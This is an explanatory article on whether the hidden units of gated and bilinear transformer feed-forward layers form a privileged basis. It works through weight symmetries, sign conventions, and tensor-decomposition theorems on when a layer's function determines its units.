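# Do the hidden units of gated linear units and bilinear layers form a privileged basis?

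## What are gated and bilinear layers, and what is a privileged basis?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, represents each token of text (a word or a piece of one) as a long vector of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, alternate with feed-forward layers, or MLPs, which work on one token's vector at a time. According to Sharkey (2023), *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, the feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

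To work out what a trained network computes, interpretability researchers have to break its layers into pieces small enough to understand. The obvious pieces of a feed-forward layer are its hidden units, or neurons. Whether they are the right pieces depends on what the layer does with them, and most current models handle them differently from the classic design.

### One notation for all the layers

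In the classic layer, each hidden unit has two weight vectors, g and p. The unit takes the dot product of g with the input x, applies an activation function σ, and multiplies p by the result. The layer's output is the sum of these vectors σ(g·x)p over all its units. The best-known activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. GELU and Swish (also called SiLU) are similar but smooth. GELU is zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Swish is z/(1 + e^(−z)).

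A gated unit has a third vector, giving it a gate vector g, a value vector v and an output vector p. It computes g·x and v·x, applies the activation function σ only to g·x, and multiplies the results, so it adds σ(g·x)(v·x)p to the output. Suppose σ is Swish and v·x is 3. If g·x is 4, the unit's activation (the number that multiplies p) is about 11.8. If g·x is −4, the activation is about −0.2, so the unit is nearly off. The activation can also be large and negative when g·x is positive and v·x is negative, which never happens with a ReLU.

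A bilinear layer is a gated layer with no activation function. Each unit adds (g·x)(v·x)p.

Papers usually stack the vectors into matrices with names like W_gate, W_up and W_down. The output of the matrix called W goes through the activation function in some papers but not in others. Many papers also leave out the constant bias terms.

### Where gating came from

Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, introduced the gated linear unit, or GLU, for language models that predict each word from a fixed window of earlier words. Their σ was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which scales v·x by a factor between 0 and 1. They argued that this helps training because the value side of the product is linear, so gradients can flow back through it without shrinking at each layer. They also tested bilinear layers, which drop the sigmoid, an idea they credited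 to Mnih and Hinton (2007). On a benchmark of almost a billion words, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 115 for a purely linear network, 61 with bilinear layers, and about 20 lower still with the sigmoid gate.

Gating reached the transformer's feed-forward layer a few years later. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the feed-forward layers of T5, a Google model with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, by gated layers with several choices of σ. Since a gated unit has three weight vectors where a classic unit has two, Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep parameters and computation equal. The models learned to fill in missing stretches of web text. These are their losses on held-out text after 524,288 training steps:

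| Layer | Activation of one hidden unit | Log-perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, g·x) | 1.677 |
| GELU | GELU(g·x) | 1.679 |
| Swish | Swish(g·x) | 1.683 |
| GLU | sigmoid(g·x)(v·x) | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | (g·x)(v·x) | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | max(0, g·x)(v·x) | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Swish(g·x)(v·x) | 1.636 |
| GeGLU | GELU(g·x)(v·x) | 1.633 |

Shazeer ran each full-length training once, and ran four shorter ones per layer type to measure the variation between runs. The short runs varied by 0.003 to 0.010, so the order of SwiGLU and GeGLU means little, while their lead of about 0.04 over the plain ReLU layer looks reliable. Surprisingly, the bilinear layer, which has no activation function, gets about 70% of SwiGLU's gain over ReLU. It also beats the sigmoid GLU, which reverses the order Dauphin and colleagues had found. In this model, at least, most of the gain seems to come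 from the multiplication. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) later found similar results in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, where bilinear layers matched SwiGLU's loss for equal training time and fell marginally behind for equal data.

Shazeer offered no explanation for any of this. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose one in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. They show that in a simplified mathematical model of two-layer networks, gating makes the training problem better conditioned, so gradient descent converges faster. They found that gating had little effect on the gap between training and test loss.

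Gated layers are now the usual choice in large language models. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted variant, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples, and Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* also describes it as replacing GELU in recent open-weight models. Google's Gemma 2 uses GeGLU, according to *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025). The main exception to gating is the squared ReLU, max(0, g·x)², which Nvidia's Nemotron-3 uses. It counts as ungated, though it is algebraically a ReGLU unit whose gate and value vectors are the same.

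The advantage of gated layers over the squared ReLU is not large. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained models of 1.2 billion parameters under a single recipe and averaged their accuracy over 12 benchmarks. SwiGLU and GeGLU each scored 48.3% and the squared ReLU scored 48.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant after correcting for the 19 methods tested. SwiGLU does better at larger scale. *Training nGPT* (2026) reports that its training loss was 1% lower than the squared ReLU's at 30 billion parameters, and that the gap widens as models grow. These comparisons all measure loss or accuracy, not whether the hidden units are interpretable.

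### What makes a set of axes special

A layer with m hidden units maps each input to a point in m-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. Other sets of axes can describe the same point. Asking whether the units form a "privileged basis" means asking whether their axes deserve special attention.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the term "privileged basis" its usual meaning. It describes networks as representing features, roughly properties of the input such as the colour red or a mention of a particular famous person, as directions in activation space. A basis is privileged when something about the architecture makes the coordinate axes special and so encourages features to align with them. Word embeddings, the vectors a model first assigns to tokens, have no privileged basis. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the weights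 that read them by M⁻¹, we get the same model with different coordinates, so there is no reason to expect the seventeenth coordinate of an embedding to mean anything. An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately prevents this change of coordinates, which is why Elhage and colleagues list the hidden layers of transformer MLPs as having a privileged basis and the residual stream as not having one.

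They note that a privileged basis gives features an incentive to align with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will, a caveat that later discussion often omits. A privileged basis only means that it makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable.

### The rotation test

One can check whether an architecture singles out its hidden axes by testing whether rotating the hidden coordinates before the elementwise step gives the same result as rotating them after it.

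In a layer with no elementwise step, the hidden vector is h = Wx and the output is Ph. Replacing W with RW and P with PRᵀ, where R is any rotation, leaves the output unchanged for every input because RᵀR is the identity. The hidden axes of such a layer are therefore an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

With a ReLU, the order of rotation and activation matters. Suppose the hidden vector is (1, −1) and R is a counterclockwise rotation by 45°. Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), which R rotates to about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating that back by 45° gives (1, −1), but the original layer would have produced (1, 0). No adjustment of the kind that worked for the linear layer can compensate for the rotation.

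With elementwise multiplication, too, the result depends on whether the rotation comes before or after. Suppose an input to a layer with two hidden units produces the gate projections a = (1, 1) and the value projections b = (1, −1). Their elementwise product is (1, −1), which the 45° rotation takes to (√2, 0). If the rotation comes first, a becomes (0, √2) and b becomes (√2, 0), so their product is (0, 0). This calculation uses no activation function, so it applies to a bilinear layer. A Swish or GELU gate adds a second elementwise step.

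### Three senses of privilege

People use "privileged basis" to mean at least three different things, one of which is passing the rotation test. A lot of confusion about gated layers comes from mixing up these meanings.

Hidden units are *fixed by the operation* if they pass the rotation test. This is a property of the architecture and can be worked out by hand.

The hidden units are *fixed by the function* if every set of weights that gives the same output for every input has the same units, apart from trivial changes such as reordering. Mathematicians call this identifiability. In principle, someone could then recover the units just by feeding inputs to the layer and observing the outputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) develops an attack of this kind on single SwiGLU and GeGLU layers.

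The hidden units are *aligned with features* if, in a trained model, single units correspond to meaningful properties of the input more than arbitrary directions do. Only experiments on trained models can show this.

If a layer's operation does not fix its axes, its function cannot fix its units, because rotated weights compute the same function. But the operation can fix the axes even when the function does not fix the units. In one of Elhage and colleagues' toy models, training pushed every unit of a ReLU layer with biases into the positive range. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the layer acted as a linear map, and its behaviour on that data could no longer single out one set of units. The layer would still have passed the rotation test, which depends only on the operation.

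Neither of these properties makes features align with hidden units. The usual obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. This works when features are sparse (rarely active), because then they seldom interfere. The result is polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks with five ReLU hidden units to represent ten features, varying only how often the features were active. When each feature was active on half of the inputs or more, every unit served a single feature. When each was active on 4% of inputs or fewer, every feature corresponded to a pair of units (five units make exactly ten pairs), so every unit served several features.

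Training can also make coordinates special when the architecture does not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter transformer whose residual stream should have had arbitrary axes. They measured kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy a distribution's tails are, across the coordinates of each activation vector. With arbitrary axes it should be about 3, but it was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Rotating the model's weights hardly changed its loss, so the model did not depend on those axes. The researchers provisionally attributed the high kurtosis to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. Algebra on the layer alone would not reveal this effect of training, though extreme values along an axis do not show that the axis aligns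 with a feature.

Doubts about neurons have led researchers to build substitutes for them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs a model's activations from a few of them at a time. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input. Both require extra training and give only approximations, so it matters whether the model's own units would suffice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends getting as much as possible from neurons before turning to substitutes, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are effectively single neurons.

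### The puzzle

Like ReLU, elementwise multiplication singles out the hidden axes on the rotation test, but a bilinear layer's output may not preserve that distinction. Pearce and colleagues point out that along any one output direction, the layer computes a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of input coordinates. They rewrite this form exactly as a weighted sum of squares along perpendicular input directions, which need not be the g or v of any hidden unit. Sharkey had already called the choice of directions for describing such a layer "somewhat arbitrary" because linear maps imply no privileged basis. That is true of the gate and value matrices taken separately, but not of the elementwise product between them.

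Suppose the two hidden units in the worked example above have the same output vector p. The layer's output is then p times the dot product of a and b, which does not change when both vectors rotate together. In the example, the rotation changes the hidden layer from (1, −1) to (0, 0), but the dot product is 0 both times, and the output would be unchanged for every other input too. So the elementwise product can pick out a particular set of hidden units even when the layer's input-output function does not. Real layers have thousands of units with differing output vectors, and SwiGLU and GeGLU apply a nonlinear function to the gate before the product, so it is not obvious how much of this freedom to rotate remains in real layers.

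## Which changes to the weights leave the layer unchanged?

Trivial symmetries are changes to a single hidden unit's weights that never alter the layer's output, whatever the input and whatever the other units do. They are compatible with the idea that hidden units are the right pieces to study, because a unit with its input vector doubled and its output vector halved is still the same unit. But they do affect which of the numbers people read off a unit are meaningful.

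Reordering the hidden units never changes a layer's output, because the output is a sum over units. In a gated layer, the vectors g, v and p have to be reordered together, as *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) points out for GLU, GeGLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU. The other symmetries change a unit's scale or sign, or exchange its vectors, and they differ between layer types.

### Rescaling, flipping and swapping

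Whether we can multiply g by a number and undo the effect later depends on the activation function. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) defines a scaling symmetry as a pair of numbers (a, b) such that σ(az) = bσ(z) for every z. For such a pair, multiplying g by a and dividing p by b leaves the layer unchanged.

For a ReLU, every positive a works, with b = a. Negative values of a fail because max(0, −z) is nonzero only where max(0, z) is zero.

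In a bilinear unit, we can multiply g by any nonzero α and v by any nonzero β without changing the output, as long as we divide p by αβ. Either factor can be negative, so we can flip the signs of any two of the three vectors. We can also exchange g and v, since (g·x)(v·x) is the same product in either order.

A ReGLU unit falls between these cases. Its gate vector g can be rescaled only by positive factors, as with any ReLU, but its value vector v can be rescaled by any nonzero factor because the value side is linear. Exchanging g and v changes the function, since only g goes through the ReLU.

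Swish and GELU allow the fewest changes. Swish has its minimum, about −0.28, at z ≈ −1.28. Multiplying g by α moves the minimum to −1.28/α, and rescaling v or p can't move it back because that only scales the curve vertically. A negative α moves the minimum to positive z. Flipping the sign of g in a Swish unit changes the unit's output by a bilinear term. The same argument applies to GELU, which has a minimum of about −0.17 at z ≈ −0.75. The function of a SwiGLU or GeGLU unit therefore determines g completely, including its length and sign.

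That leaves v and p. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that multiplying v by any nonzero number, including −1, and dividing p by the same number preserves a gated layer. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the same rule. The weight-recovery attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* can estimate the length of g from queries, because that length changes the shape of the unit's response. For v and p, it can recover only the matrix pvᵀ, which this rescaling leaves unchanged.

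The table collects the results. α and β can be any nonzero numbers unless it gives a restriction.

| Layer | One unit adds | Rescalings that change nothing | Can g and v swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, g·x)p | αg, p/α, with α > 0 | no v |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, g·x)²p | αg, p/α², with α > 0 | no v |
| GELU or Swish, ungated | σ(g·x)p | none | no v |
| Bilinear | (g·x)(v·x)p | αg, βv, p/(αβ) | yes |
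| ReGLU | max(0, g·x)(v·x)p | αg, βv, p/(αβ), with α > 0 | no |
| SwiGLU, GeGLU | σ(g·x)(v·x)p | βv, p/β | no |

If the layer has bias terms, the bias beside g or v takes the same factor as its vector.

### One unit in numbers

Suppose a unit has g = (1, 2), v = (3, −1) and p = (1, −2), and receives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). For the first input, g·x = 3 and v·x = 2. For the second, g·x = −1 and v·x = 4. The table lists the first coordinate of the output for both inputs, and the second coordinate is always −2 times the first.

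| Change to the weights | g | v | p | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (3, −1) | (1, −2) | 6, −4 | 6, 0 | 5.72, −1.08 |
| Double g, halve p | (2, 4) | (3, −1) | (0.5, −1) | 6, −4 | 6, 0 | 5.99, −0.48 |
| Negate v and p | (1, 2) | (−3, 1) | (−1, 2) | 6, −4 | 6, 0 | 5.72, −1.08 |
| Negate g and v | (−1, −2) | (−3, 1) | (1, −2) | 6, −4 | 0, −4 | 0.28, −2.92 |
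| Swap g and v | (3, −1) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | 6, −4 | 6, −4 | 5.28, −3.93 |

All five weight settings give the same bilinear unit, but only three give the same ReGLU unit and only two give the same SwiGLU unit. Swapping g and v in the ReGLU unit leaves the output unchanged for the first input but changes it for the second, so agreement on a few inputs is weak evidence that two settings give the same unit.

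The unit's activation can change even when the output doesn't. For the first input, the bilinear unit's activation is 6 with the original weights, 12 after doubling g and halving p, and −6 after negating v and p.

### Elementwise multiplication fixes the axes

The changes so far have each affected one unit at a time, whereas rotations mix units. The 45° rotation in the earlier example did not pass through an elementwise product, and neither does any other linear change of hidden coordinates except reordering and rescaling.

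Let a and b be the vectors of gate and value projections, and a⊙b their elementwise product. Suppose we change a with an invertible matrix A and b with an invertible matrix B, and some matrix C applied after the product has the same effect:

(Aa)⊙(Bb) = C(a⊙b) for all a and b.

1. Let a have a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and let b have a 1 in a different position j. Then a⊙b is zero, so the left side must be zero too. Its k-th coordinate is A_ki·B_kj, so A_ki·B_kj = 0 whenever i ≠ j.
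2. Row k of A has some nonzero entry, because A is invertible. Call it A_ki. By step 1, every entry of row k of B outside position i is zero. Row k of B can't be entirely zero, so B_ki is nonzero, and the same argument in reverse makes every other entry of row k of A zero.
3. Each row of A and of B therefore has a single nonzero entry, in the same position for both. Different rows must use different positions, or the matrices would not be invertible. So A and B reorder the coordinates in the same way and rescale them, and C does the same reordering with the two sets of factors multiplied together.

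A Swish or GELU gate narrows this further, since A can then only reorder.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes pass through various activation functions in this sense. For a ReLU, they found that only reorderings combined with positive rescalings do, and these are exactly the matrices that map the positive half-axes onto one another. For a power such as z², which is a bilinear unit whose g and v are equal, the rescalings can have either sign, as they can for multiplication. Multiplication therefore singles out the same axes as a ReLU but doesn't distinguish their positive halves from their negative halves.

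Godfrey and colleagues speculated that this algebra might justify studying individual neurons, and tested the idea on image classifiers. They counted how many units matched a human concept, then rotated the coordinates and counted again. In a ResNet-50 layer that ends in a ReLU, the count fell as they rotated away from the original axes. A version trained without that ReLU had far fewer matching units even before rotation, and its count didn't fall. This is decent evidence that when an operation fixes the axes, features can come to align with them, though none of the networks had gated layers.

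The proof lets a and b vary freely, but in a real layer both come from the same input x, and the output vectors then combine the products. So changes that mix several units can still preserve the output, as they did for the two units that shared one output vector.

### What a ReLU has that multiplication lacks

A ReLU unit has a natural sign. Its activation is never negative, so it either adds a positive multiple of p or adds nothing, and it makes sense to say that it promotes whatever p represents. A multiplicative unit adds a multiple of p on some inputs and subtracts one on others, and the choice of which to call positive is arbitrary.

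A ReLU unit is also off for half of all input directions, which makes it easier to interpret because we can ignore the units that are off for a given token. A bilinear unit is off only when one of its projections is exactly zero, which almost never happens. It also responds identically to x and −x, because the two sign changes cancel.

Finally, the two factors of a bilinear unit are interchangeable. Pearce and colleagues write the unit's activation as x·(gvᵀ)x and show that only the symmetric part of gvᵀ, ½(gvᵀ + vgᵀ), affects the result. Swapping g and v leaves this symmetric part unchanged, so there is no reason to call one the gate and the other the value, or to think that one determines whether the unit fires and the other how much.

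With a ReLU on the gate, a unit is zero on half of the input space, and g and v can no longer be swapped without changing the layer, as they can in a bilinear layer. Both are approximately true with Swish or GELU, whose gates are small but nonzero when g·x is slightly negative. With all three, the unit's sign is still arbitrary, because negating both v and the unit's output weights leaves the layer unchanged.

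### Which measurements depend on a convention

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in OLMo-7B, an open language model with SwiGLU layers. Its output vector points away from the token "when", and its strongest activation is −6.14, so this activation promotes "when". If we negate v and p, the same neuron has an activation of +6.14 and an output vector that points towards "when". Both descriptions are equally correct, so we need to know how the researcher chose the sign to interpret the statement "this neuron activated negatively".

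This affects published counts of prediction and suppression neurons. Gurnee and colleagues defined these types for models without gating. A prediction neuron's output vector raises the probability of particular tokens, and a suppression neuron's output vector lowers it. The distinction relies on activations being positive. To apply it to gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign of the activation from the sign of the cosine between g and v. If the two vectors point in similar directions, an input that opens the gate probably makes v·x positive as well. They found 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons among the model's 352,256 neurons.

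They call this guess not very trustworthy, and their own examples support this. The sign of the cosine matches the sign of the largest activation in only four of the six neurons they examined closely. One of the two mismatched neurons has a cosine of −0.72, far from zero, but its largest activation is positive. Most neurons have a cosine close to zero, where its sign is weak evidence. An alternative is to choose signs so that each neuron's largest activation on a sample of text is positive, but then the signs depend on the sample.

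Some cosines are meaningful without a sign convention. In a ReLU layer, the cosine between g and p is meaningful because positive rescaling doesn't affect it. In SwiGLU, GeGLU and ReGLU layers, v and p can only change sign together, so the cosine between them keeps its sign. The cosines between g and p and between g and v change sign when v and p do, which is why Gerstner and Schütze report their absolute values. The sign of the product of these two cosines is still meaningful. In the worked example, negating v and p changes the cosine between g and p from −0.6 to 0.6, while the cosine between v and p stays at 0.71.

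In a bilinear layer, even the cosine between v and p can change sign, because negating both g and v leaves the function unchanged. Swapping g and v also exchanges their cosines with p. Only the sign of the product of all three pairwise cosines stays the same under every weight change that preserves the function.

Ranking the neurons of a SwiGLU layer by the size of their activations has a similar problem, because each neuron's activation has its own arbitrary scale. The length of what the neuron adds to the output, |σ(g·x)(v·x)| times |p|, doesn't depend on that scale. Scaling every p to length 1 and adjusting v to compensate makes the two rankings agree. *Cryptanalytic Extraction* instead scales v and p to equal length.

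In SwiGLU and GeGLU layers, the length of g affects the function, while |v| and |p| affect it only through their product. In ReGLU and bilinear layers, all three lengths affect the function only through their product. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) makes the equivalent point that, for consecutive weight matrices with a ReLU between them, the product of their norms affects the function and the ratio doesn't.

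*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying v by a number and dividing p by it rescales their raw gradients in opposite directions, so ranking weights by gradient size depends on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying each weight by its own gradient cancels the effect. The scale also matters if training continues. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), a 48-layer SwiGLU model trained from rescaled weights ended with perplexity about 35 points worse than with a method that corrects for the rescaling, though this was a single run.

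Equivalent weights can also differ in storage size. Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, searched for the reorderings and rescalings that make the weights compress best, using powers of two as the scaling factors in SwiGLU layers. Multiplying by a power of two normally changes only a stored number's exponent, so it adds no rounding error. The search reduced the compressed size by only about 14 kilobytes on a model that compresses to roughly 208 megabytes.

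Conventions matter most when comparing two models. The usual method pairs units whose activations have the highest correlation. If a unit has the opposite sign in the second model, its true partner has the most negative correlation, so this method misses it. Sweeney demonstrated the failure on coordinates of the residual stream, which also have arbitrary signs in many current models. After reordering and flipping the coordinates of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Sweeney recovered about half of the pairs using signed correlations and all of them using absolute values. Gated hidden units allow the same sign flips, so matching them also calls for absolute values.

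Even a perfect convention won't always make the units of two models correspond. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another, trained from a different random start. When they joined the networks at a ReLU layer and allowed only reordering and positive rescaling of its units, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points for most layers. Allowing any linear map plus a constant shift nearly eliminated the drop. So separately trained networks have similar units, but they differ by more than the order and positive scale of those units.

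## When does a bilinear layer's function determine its hidden units?

Elementwise multiplication fixes the hidden axes, but different sets of units can still add up to the same function. Whether this happens in a bilinear layer depends mostly on the number of output coordinates and the directions of the output vectors.

### The layer tensor

Each output coordinate of a bilinear layer is a quadratic polynomial in the coordinates of x. Each such polynomial equals x·Qx for exactly one symmetric matrix Q, called the interaction matrix of that output coordinate. Stacking the interaction matrices of all output coordinates gives a three-way array, the layer tensor. Sharkey analyses bilinear layers through arrays of this kind, as do Pearce and colleagues.

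Many matrices give the same polynomial unless we require symmetry. For x₁x₂, the entries in row 1, column 2 and row 2, column 1 can be any two numbers that add up to 1, and the symmetric choice is ½ for both. We write S for the symmetric part of a unit's gvᵀ, the only part that affects the output.

The layer tensor and the layer's function f determine each other, so two layers compute the same function exactly when they have the same layer tensor. To recover the tensor from f, let eᵢ be the input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The vector f(eᵢ + eⱼ) − f(eᵢ) − f(eⱼ) contains twice the (i, j) entry of every interaction matrix. At an input width of 1024, evaluating the layer on 524,800 well-chosen inputs determines the whole tensor.

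A layer's m units give one way to write its tensor as a sum of m terms, each combining a unit's matrix S with its output vector p. The function determines the units exactly when the tensor has only one such decomposition. Bias terms don't change the problem much. Pearce and colleagues absorb them by appending a constant 1 to the input, which raises the input width by one.

### What one unit contributes

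The identity ab = ((a+b)² − (a−b)²)/4 turns a product into a difference of two squares. With a = g·x and b = v·x, a unit computes

(g·x)(v·x) = ¼((g+v)·x)² − ¼((g−v)·x)².

So S has rank at most two. If we rescale g and v to equal length, which is a trivial symmetry, then g+v and g−v are perpendicular and are the eigenvectors of S. For vectors of any length, the eigenvalues are

(g·v + |g||v|)/2 and (g·v − |g||v|)/2.

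Since g·v lies between −|g||v| and |g||v|, the first eigenvalue is never negative and the second is never positive. Unless g and v are parallel, the first is strictly positive and the second strictly negative. In the earlier worked example, g = (1, 2) and v = (3, −1), so g·v = 1, |g||v| ≈ 7.07, and the eigenvalues are about 4.04 and −3.04.

The step can also be reversed. A quadratic form with one positive and one negative eigenvalue factors into two linear forms, as x² − y² factors into (x+y)(x−y), and the factors are unique apart from their order and scale. So S determines g and v up to the trivial symmetries, and any other ambiguity in a layer must come from adding units together.

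### Along one output direction, the units are ambiguous

The layer's output along a direction u is x·GᵀDVx, where the rows of G are the gate vectors, the rows of V are the value vectors, and D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are u·p for each unit.

If every u·p is nonzero, we can replace G with AG and V with D⁻¹A⁻ᵀDV for any invertible m×m matrix A. The output becomes x·GᵀAᵀDD⁻¹A⁻ᵀDVx, which simplifies to the original output x·GᵀDVx for every x. The rotations in the earlier example with a shared output vector are a special case, since A can also stretch and shear.

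For example, two units can compute x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, one multiplying x₁ by x₂ and the other multiplying x₃ by x₄. But for every number t,

(x₁ + t·x₃)x₂ + x₃(x₄ − t·x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄,

because the two terms in t·x₂x₃ cancel. At t = 1, the first unit's gate vector has turned by 45° and mixes x₁ with x₃. At t = 100 it is almost entirely x₃. Nothing in the function favours t = 0, even though it gives the units that look tidiest. And t describes only a small part of the freedom. Two units with four inputs have 16 gate and value weights, the function imposes 10 equations on them, and rescaling accounts for two of the six remaining dimensions, which leaves a four-dimensional family of different pairs of units.

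A bilinear layer's function may not determine how many hidden units the layer has. For example, one unit can compute x² − y² as (x+y)(x−y), and two units can compute it as the sum of x·x and −y·y. There are also infinitely many two-unit versions, since x² − y² equals (cx + sy)² − (sx + cy)² whenever c² − s² = 1.

The minimum number of units needed to compute one output is the number of positive or negative eigenvalues of its interaction matrix, whichever is larger, because each unit supplies at most one of each. If the input width is 1024, one output never needs more than 1024 units.

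Squared units, which are bilinear units with g = v, have the same problem. A general quadratic form in n+1 variables has infinitely many decompositions into n+1 squares (*A counterexample to a conjecture on simultaneous Waring identifiability*, 2023). *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2025) lists the cases in which networks that raise projections to a power and sum them into one output have redundant weights. Cubes and fourth powers have only four isolated cases in total, but networks of squares have redundant weights whenever there are at least two units and fewer units than inputs.

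### A second output can settle the matter

Suppose the two units in the example also feed a second output, which adds the first unit's product to twice the second unit's product. The outputs are then x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄. Replacing the units with their versions for any value of t leaves the first output unchanged, but the second becomes x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄ − t·x₂x₃, which is wrong unless t = 0.

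This also works for larger layers, by an argument that researchers usually credit to Robert Jennrich. The argument involves finding directions that simplify two interaction matrices at once. For simplicity, assume that the input width is 2m and that the layer's 2m gate and value vectors are linearly independent.

1. Choose two output directions u and w along which every unit contributes, and call their interaction matrices Qᵤ and Q_w. Both are invertible.
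2. Compute QᵤQ_w⁻¹. This matrix multiplies a unit's g and v by the same number, the ratio (u·p)/(w·p) for that unit.
3. If every unit has a different ratio, each eigenvalue belongs to one unit, and its eigenvectors fill the plane spanned by that unit's g and v.
4. Any other m-unit layer with the same function has the same Qᵤ and Q_w, and so the same planes. Splitting Qᵤ along these planes gives each unit's S up to scale, and S determines g and v. The other output coordinates then determine p.

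In the example, QᵤQ_w⁻¹ has eigenvalues 1 and ½, each appearing twice. One eigenspace contains the x₁ and x₂ directions and the other contains the x₃ and x₄ directions, so the units are unique.

*On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) gives a general form of this theorem, which De Lathauwer proved in 2008. It concerns block-term decompositions, which write a tensor as a sum of low-rank matrices, each combined with a vector. A bilinear unit is such a term, with a matrix of rank at most two. If all the gate and value vectors are linearly independent and no two output vectors are parallel, the decomposition is unique and an eigenvalue calculation finds it. The layer can have more than 2m inputs.

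*Generic identifiability of pairs of ternary forms* (2021) states the corresponding classical result for squared units. Two general quadratic forms can be written as weighted sums of the same squares, with as many squares as variables. This description is unique exactly when the pair's discriminant is nonzero, meaning that no two squares have the same ratio between their weights in the two forms.

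### How many units do the theorems cover?

Linear independence is a strong condition. At an input width of 1024, the gate and value vectors of at most 512 units can all be linearly independent, while a typical gated layer of that width has around 3072 units. Other theorems allow the vectors to be dependent.

Joseph Kruskal published the best known uniqueness condition in 1977. It uses a stricter version of matrix rank, now called the Kruskal rank, which is the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. A decomposition into R terms, each combining three vectors, is unique if the Kruskal ranks of the three matrices that hold those vectors add up to at least 2R + 2. In 1024 dimensions, each Kruskal rank is at most 1024, so the sum is at most 3072 and the condition can hold only for R up to 1535. A layer with 3072 units can't meet it, because it would need a sum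 of 6146.

Kruskal's theorem also doesn't apply directly to bilinear units, because it concerns the sum of the unsymmetrised matrices gvᵀ combined with p, which the layer's function doesn't determine. It does apply to squared units, for which gvᵀ is already symmetric. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar condition for layers with power activations, which also gives a limit of 1535 for squared units at this size. For bilinear units, Domanov and De Lathauwer take a block version of the theorem from the 2008 work, which replaces single vectors with pairs. It also requires linearly independent output vectors, and it covers up to 1022 units.

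These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a layer that fails them may still determine its hidden units. Counting parameters suggests that the true limit on the number of units is far higher than the conditions imply. Each unit has 3 × 1024 weights, and two of these degrees of freedom are trivial rescalings, so 3072 units have about 9.4 million free parameters. The layer tensor has 1024 × 524,800 entries, or about 537 million, and each gives an equation that an alternative set of units would have to satisfy. With so many more equations than unknowns, a second solution would be surprising. By this count, the equations would outnumber the free parameters for layers of up to about 175,000 units.

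The count alone is not a proof, because equations can depend on one another, as they do in several known families of tensors. In this case, two recent theorems together complete the proof, at least for weights in general position.

The first is in Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023), *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties*. Applied to a layer, it counts the independent directions in which the function can move when we change the weights slightly. One bilinear unit can move it in 3070 directions. If the directions for different units are all independent, no small nontrivial change to the weights leaves the function unchanged, so there is no continuous family of alternatives.

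Blomenhofer and Casarotti prove this independence by adding randomly chosen units one at a time and tracking how much each new unit's directions overlap with those already covered. Once there is any overlap, it grows with every added unit until the directions fill the whole space. If it stopped growing before then, there would be a smaller subspace that every linear change of inputs and outputs preserves, and no such subspace exists. Since the overlap can't exceed 3070 dimensions, it can grow at most 3070 times. The independence therefore lasts until the number of units is within about 3070 of the limit from the parameter count.

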